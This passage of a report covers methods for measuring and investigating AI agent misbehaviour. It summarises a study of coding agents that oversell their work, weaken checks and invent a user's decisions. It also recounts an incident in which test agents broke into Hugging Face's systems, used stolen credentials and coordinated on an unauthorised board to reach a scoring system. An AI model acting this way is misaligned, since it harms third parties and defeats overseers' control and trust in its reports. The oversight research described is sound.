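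Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. Anthropic therefore recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable". It also strongly advises against using the size of a cluster to measure how common a behaviour is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Fixed categories are better for counting. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

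Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters, and they couldn't. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) consider that audit too narrow. They tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and showed that private information can leak despite its layered protections.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

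Transluce's August 2026 study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had the advantage that its researchers could read the transcripts. About 5,000 of the 8,600 sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a growing public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and the rest were Transluce's own.

The study measured two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission. A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as when the agent persisted after the user objected, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. In one severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to the agent's questions, and the agent made up the user's decisions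 and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

Claude Fable drafted the judges' instructions from descriptions and annotated transcripts, and staff rewrote them where necessary. The staff then ran the judges on 100 random sessions, read some of the severe flags, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the rules. Claude Opus 5 then judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol challenged the severe flags.

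| | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The write-up gives no precision or recall for the final judges, so it is hard to say how far these rates are from what people would have found. The severe rates are probably too low, because the judges had to answer "no" when the transcript didn't prove severity and had difficulty detecting what an agent had left out, such as a review it never started. The 34.7% could be too high or too low, because it includes many borderline cases, such as an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" without being able to see the page.

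Roughly 95 of the 4,990 sessions (1.9%) contained severe monitor evasion, and one developer accounted for 41 of those cases. Without them, the rate would be a little over 1%. That developer's instructions had explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. An ordinary 95% interval for the 1.9% rate is about ±0.4 points, but treating each developer's sessions as a cluster would widen it to roughly ±1.5 points, depending on how many sessions that developer had. The sample therefore gives a much less precise estimate for developers in general than 4,990 independent sessions would.

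The evasion rate also depends on the choice of denominator, because an agent can't evade a check in a session that has none. If only 40% of sessions had a check that applied, for example, severe evasion in 1.9% of all sessions would be severe evasion in 4.8% of the sessions where it was possible. Some of the difference between the two sets of sessions may also come from a difference in the share that had such a check.

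The study warns against using these data to compare models. Opus 4.7 oversold its work in 17.4% of sessions and Opus 4.6 in 34.5%, but developers had used them for different tasks, and only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7.

### Following a rate over time

A team that labels a random sample every week needs to know whether a high week is a real change or chance. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The team plots each week's rate on a chart with a line at the usual rate and limits three standard errors above and below it:

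p ± 3√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a baseline of 2% and 500 labels a week, the standard error is 0.63 points and the upper limit is about 3.9%, so it takes twenty failures in a week to raise an alarm. The lower limit is 0.1%, so a week with no failures is also suspicious. The chatbot may have improved, but some conversations may be missing from the log, or a new reviewer may have misunderstood the codebook.

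The limits are wide so that false alarms are rare, and as a result the chart is slow to detect moderate changes.

| True rate | Chance of an upper alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.3% | about 6 years |
| 2.5% | 3% | about 35 weeks |
| 3% | 12% | about 8 weeks |
| 4% | 53% | about 2 weeks |

Gradual changes are even easier to miss. If the rate of harmful answers rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% over half a year, there is about a 70% chance of no alarm in that time. By then, with 100,000 conversations a week, the chatbot would be giving 500 more harmful answers a week than before.

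A cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from week to week. Suppose the team expects 10 failures a week and wants to notice a rise to 15. It subtracts the midpoint, 12.5, from each week's count and keeps a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Counts of 14, 15, 13, 17 and 16 give totals of 1.5, 4, 4.5, 9 and 12.5. With an alarm at 10, the team would investigate in the fifth week, although no single week came near 20 failures. This chart would detect a rise to 3% in four or five weeks on average, with roughly as few false alarms as the ordinary chart.

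Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent and the baseline is stable. If the sampled conversations are clustered, with a design effect of 2, the upper limit should be 4.7%, and a team that used 3.9% would get many false alarms. A baseline from several months of data will show whether ordinary weeks vary more than the formula predicts.

A new codebook can also make the system's behaviour appear to change. Suppose the team decides that failing to ask about pregnancy now counts as harmful, and the next week 4.4% of conversations are labelled harmful. To check whether the codebook caused the increase, reviewers can label 500 conversations from before the change with both versions. If they find 10 harmful conversations (2%) under the old rules and 21 (4.2%) under the new ones, the codebook accounts for most of the increase. The team should then mark the change on the chart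 and start a new baseline. Without this check, a stricter codebook could cause a false alarm, and a more lenient one could hide a real deterioration.

A new scanner model or a new group of reviewers can have the same effect. OpenAI warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time because its taxonomies and tools keep changing. Anyone who wants to show that a rate has fallen over several years therefore has to keep some old conversations to relabel, which may conflict with a promise to delete them.

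### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor who wants to check a company's reported failure rate needs either all the outputs or a random sample that the company couldn't have manipulated. The company can prove that it didn't choose the sample in four steps:

1. The company numbers every conversation from the period and calculates a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
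2. It gives the auditor the list of fingerprints, which doesn't reveal the conversations.
3. The auditor then picks the sample with a random number that neither side could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery.
4. The company provides the selected conversations, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprints.

Recording a fingerprint of each listed conversation before the draw stops the company from replacing a bad one afterward. It doesn't reveal conversations that the company left off the list, so the auditor still needs an independent total to compare with the list. If the company removes personal data first, it should calculate the fingerprints from the redacted text.

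The auditor also needs the codebook with its past versions, each reviewer's labels before adjudication, and the scanner's error rates with the counts behind them, because a recall of 90% is weak evidence if it comes from ten examples. With these materials, the auditor can relabel part of the sample and recalculate the result. The three cases differ a lot in how much of this material they provide.

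| | OpenAI's estimates | Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Coding-agent study |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the outputs were chosen | Not described | Random samples drawn by Anthropic | Public dataset and Transluce's own sessions |
| Definitions | Short descriptions | The researchers' questions | Full instructions to the judges |
| Data that others can check | None | Clusters and counts | Raw data |
| Error rates | Clinicians' agreement on answers only | For topics only | None given |

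The coding-agent study is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can read the public sessions and relabel them. It is also the only one in which the developers' work was already largely public.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, and providers must monitor their systems after release. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. For many high-risk systems, the provider can check compliance itself, without an independent assessment. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't high-risk, though since August 2025 developers of the most powerful models have had to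 evaluate them and to track and report serious incidents.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York City requires an independent audit of software that helps employers choose candidates, and has enforced this since July 2023. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and doesn't have to read any of its outputs.

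Neither the AI Act nor California's law gives an outside auditor a general right to draw a random sample of a chatbot's conversations. For now, that kind of audit depends mostly on what the company will agree to.

### Access, privacy and trade secrets

The case for outside access is that a company otherwise chooses the questions, definitions and results. Even a company that intends to be honest may prefer the definition that gives a lower rate. Anthropic itself argues that researchers outside the labs have poor options, because published analyses often address the lab's questions and public datasets may not represent ordinary use.

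Users have a strong argument against letting outsiders read their conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about a miscarriage hasn't agreed to let a university or a government contractor read the conversation, even with their name removed. Asking for consent helps, but users who agree may differ from those who don't. METR's study in the Anthropic pilot, for instance, covered only Claude Code users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models.

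Companies also have secrets to protect, such as their instructions to the model, their customers' code and the weaknesses of their safeguards. Some of this secrecy benefits the public. In the pilot, Anthropic removed or edited clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These changes affected less than 5% of conversations in each study. But a company could hide embarrassing results and give the same reason, and a researcher who saw only the edited version would have difficulty noticing.

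Gated access is a compromise that lets a few approved people read sensitive material under strict conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act has such a scheme for very large online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data on risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it can't simply refuse.

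A similar arrangement for chatbots could let an auditor read 300 random conversations on the company's premises, without copying them, and publish only counts. The reading would take about 50 hours, and if the auditor found no mislabelled conversation, the error rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. The contract should state what the company may remove from the auditor's report. In Anthropic's pilot, the company could object only on grounds of user privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. This is narrower than a general right to approve the text, although "confidential information" could cover a lot.

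Gated reading and aggregated data would work well together. Hundreds of researchers could use categories and counts from a system such as Clio, while a few auditors read enough of the conversations to find out how often the categories are wrong. Some users would still object to a stranger reading their conversations. Removing those conversations at their request would make the sample slightly less representative, but that seems acceptable as long as the auditors know how many were removed.

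## Investigations in which AI agents do most of the reading

Reading 300 random conversations can show how often a system goes wrong, but it's much less useful for finding out how a particular incident happened, because the decisive events may be in a handful of transcripts. When there are too many transcripts for people to read, investigators can give the whole collection to AI agents. The agents search it, summarise what they find, answer questions and pass selected excerpts to people, who work mainly from the summaries and excerpts.

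### Why the errors are harder to measure

A scanner applies one rule to every transcript and returns a label, such as "attacked an outside company: yes". An investigator might instead ask an agent why the attack began. The agent then decides which transcripts to open, how much of each to read and what to report, and answers with a written account.

There are no reference labels for an agent's account of what it found, because nobody has a list of everything the account should contain. People can check each statement in it, but they cannot easily tell what it leaves out. Different questions also lead to different searches, so an agent that was reliable on one question may not be reliable on another.

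Information can get lost at several stages. Suppose that agents notice 90% of the important events, a coordinating agent includes 80% of those in its report, and the investigator notices 70% of those when reading it. The investigator then learns of only about half the events (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50), although no single stage seems especially bad.

Robin Sloan's *digital pantograph* points out that when a model reads documents to answer a question, people also lose the new questions they would have come up with by reading the documents themselves. This matters most early in an investigation, when people don't yet know what to ask.

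### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Most entries were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were individual messages.

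Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 novels. At 100,000 words per novel and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 67,000 hours, or 33 working years, to read them once. Even 1,300 people reading one transcript each would need more than a working week, and none of them would know how their transcript related to the others.

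The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits and raised the limit on how much text the model could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Much of the work was twelve sweeps through all the transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. For every section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts where necessary and wrote a report. The first step resembles a scanner, but it selects the most relevant entries instead of labelling every one. The final report also depends on what the second agent chose to follow up.

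### Did the transcripts cover the incident?

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, and most of them never found the message board. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's website. This kind of search can miss agents that contributed in other ways.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent look for the transcript where each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and found the transcripts for 25%. The search had missed some matches, so the true share was probably slightly higher, and METR puts it at roughly 30%.

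OpenAI then built a larger set with a simpler search for every test transcript that contained the board's address. This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. The investigators drew another 100 messages, leaving out file fragments, and traced those too.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
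| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 successes in 100 give a 95% Wilson interval of 94.6% to 99.8%. The transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, because some end early or have gaps.

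An AI agent also did the tracing, which is a good task to delegate because when the agent finds a message in a transcript, a person can open the passage and confirm the match. The test can't detect agents that only read the board, or conversations that took place elsewhere. The investigators found some of those and believe they were a small minority.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that before the third visit the investigators couldn't tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was real coordination or a kind of play-acting. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the ones that carried it out. Without the random messages, they might have published a plausible account based on less than a third of the activity.

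### What people checked themselves

The investigators read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts. An agent usually chose these parts, though OpenAI's researchers suggested some and the investigators picked others at random. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, said in a post on X that they tried to check the most important claims by hand.

People could check some results much better than others. For example, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an agent estimated them from the times shown in some tool outputs. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. This test mostly covered stretches with many known times,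 so METR warns that other estimates may be hours off.

The agents' motives were harder to check. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and concluded that 97 wanted access to the test's scoring system or information about it. The investigators had no time to examine these labels closely, so the 97% figure has much weaker support than the times, though it looks just as precise.

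The conclusion that few agents wrote about alerting anyone is fairly safe, even if the sweep behind it was poor. The sweep looked for agents that considered alerting a human and returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. If it had missed nine out of ten real cases, there would still have been at most about 60 among 1,300 transcripts, or less than 5%. The finding that no agent thought the attack was part of its task is less secure, because it came from a scan of only 10 to 30 transcripts. Even if the scan covered 30 and made no mistakes, up to about 10% of agents could have thought so.

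### Errors in the machine analysis

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators had little time to read the reports on three of the twelve sweeps. Delegating to agents had greatly reduced the reading, but there was still too much for three people.

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One sweep missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence, so they treated its count as a minimum. The share of agents found to have committed one kind of misconduct also depended on the definition, with about 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under a looser one.

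METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved. The second review made the account worse, and this kind of error can skew hundreds of summaries in the same direction.

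GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. Cotra said that if it had tried to hide the most worrying material, their method would not have protected them. The mistakes they describe look more like carelessness and poor judgement than deliberate deception, but the investigators can't use other summaries from the same model to show that these were honest.

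The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also think a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and the reading-time estimate supports this. But they may not have needed to rely on agents equally for every question, and people could have done more of the reading in a longer investigation.

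Albergotti takes the case as evidence that people can't yet rely on AI to keep other AI in check. This seems right about unsupervised agents, but the investigation did produce a detailed account, some of it well tested. Greenblatt thinks the team worked out the overall story and understood the agents' reasoning fairly well on some important topics. He is pessimistic about later cases because he expects incidents to become harder to understand faster than AI help improves. The agents in this case also wrote their reasoning in ordinary language, which future models may not do.

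### Records that the agents could change

The agents had altered some of the records the investigators used, so important facts need confirmation from a source the agents couldn't change, most obviously another organisation's records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. This is strong evidence that the two companies were looking at the same incident, though it doesn't show what the agents were trying to do.

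Even complete and accurate transcripts would leave out some causes. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), aviation investigators sort causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influences. Transcripts show the acts and some of the conditions. In this case, many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat. Finding out why nobody stopped them requires interviews and company documents. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but the company's safeguards and its response were outside the agreed scope.

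### How people respond to a model's suggestions

Delegated reading relies on people to notice when an agent is wrong. Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that they often don't.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's answers to questions with and without help from a model. The researchers looked separately at 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, where human judgement would be most valuable. People who saw the model's two leading answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people without help when the model was right. They were 5.3 points more accurate when it was wrong, but that difference could easily have been chance.

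People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more often than not, which means they were poor at catching its mistakes. But their accuracy on these questions didn't fall, so many of them would probably have been wrong without help too.

The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) judged sentences with several kinds of help. When they saw the model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the model had misjudged. A written justification can therefore make a mistake more convincing. Raters seemed less likely to follow the model when they saw two of its outputs side by side, each supporting a different judgement.

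Whether help improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. If help raises accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong, people do better with help as long as the model is right more than 37% of the time. An average gain may not help an investigator much, though, because the model's mistakes may be concentrated in the cases that matter most, such as subtle deception.

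Neither experiment involved long transcripts. The participants could see every question, whereas an investigator sees mainly what the agents pass on. Over-reliance could therefore be a bigger problem in an investigation, since even a sceptical reader can't question passages the agents left out.

### Checking a delegated investigation

Like a scanner, an analysis agent should cite the passage behind each claim. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript, but a person has to judge whether it supports the claim, often by reading the text around it. The investigators at OpenAI first thought that a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. When there are thousands of claims, people can check all the important ones and a random sample of the rest. If all 60 claims in a random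 sample are correct, probably no more than about 5% of the claims it was drawn from are wrong.

Citations work less well for general claims. Three good quotations can't show that most agents knew they were breaking the rules. For a claim like that, the investigating agent should supply its label for every transcript, so that people can check a random sample as they would with a scanner's labels.

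People should also read some random excerpts in full before they see any summary of them. One hundred excerpts at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. That is too few excerpts to find a rare event, but reading them lets people come up with their own questions. It can also reveal a slant in the summaries. If people describe an agent's conduct as deceptive in 20 of the excerpts, and the analysis agent does so in only 11 of those, its other summaries probably understate deception too. The excerpts should come from random points in the combined text, because taking one from each transcript would give short transcripts too much weight.

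Planted cases test what the agents miss. Someone who isn't involved in the analysis adds, say, 20 examples with known answers to copies of the transcripts, and keeps a list so that the team can remove them from its counts. A case should count as found only if it reaches a person, because a correct finding is no use if nobody reads it. If 15 of the 20 reach a person, the estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 53% to 89%. The true recall may be lower if the planted examples are unusually blatant, like many of the prompted ones in MALT. Real cases that people have already confirmed are a better test, as long as the agents haven't seen them.

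Another safeguard is to have a second model, from a different developer, do the same search independently. The second model is less likely to share the first model's habits, or to conceal that model's role if the first model took part in the incident. People can then concentrate on the points where the two reports differ. Comparing the reports may also help them, as side-by-side outputs seemed to help raters.

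Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many cases both models missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose people confirm 30 of the first model's cases and 24 of the second's, with 18 cases on both lists. The first model found 18 of the second's 24 cases, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all cases, the total is 30 / 0.75, or 40. The two lists together contain 36, so both models missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because a subtle case that one model misses is one the other is likely to miss too.

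A company may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. Investigators could then run an open-weight model on the company's own computers, although it might be less capable than the company's best model.
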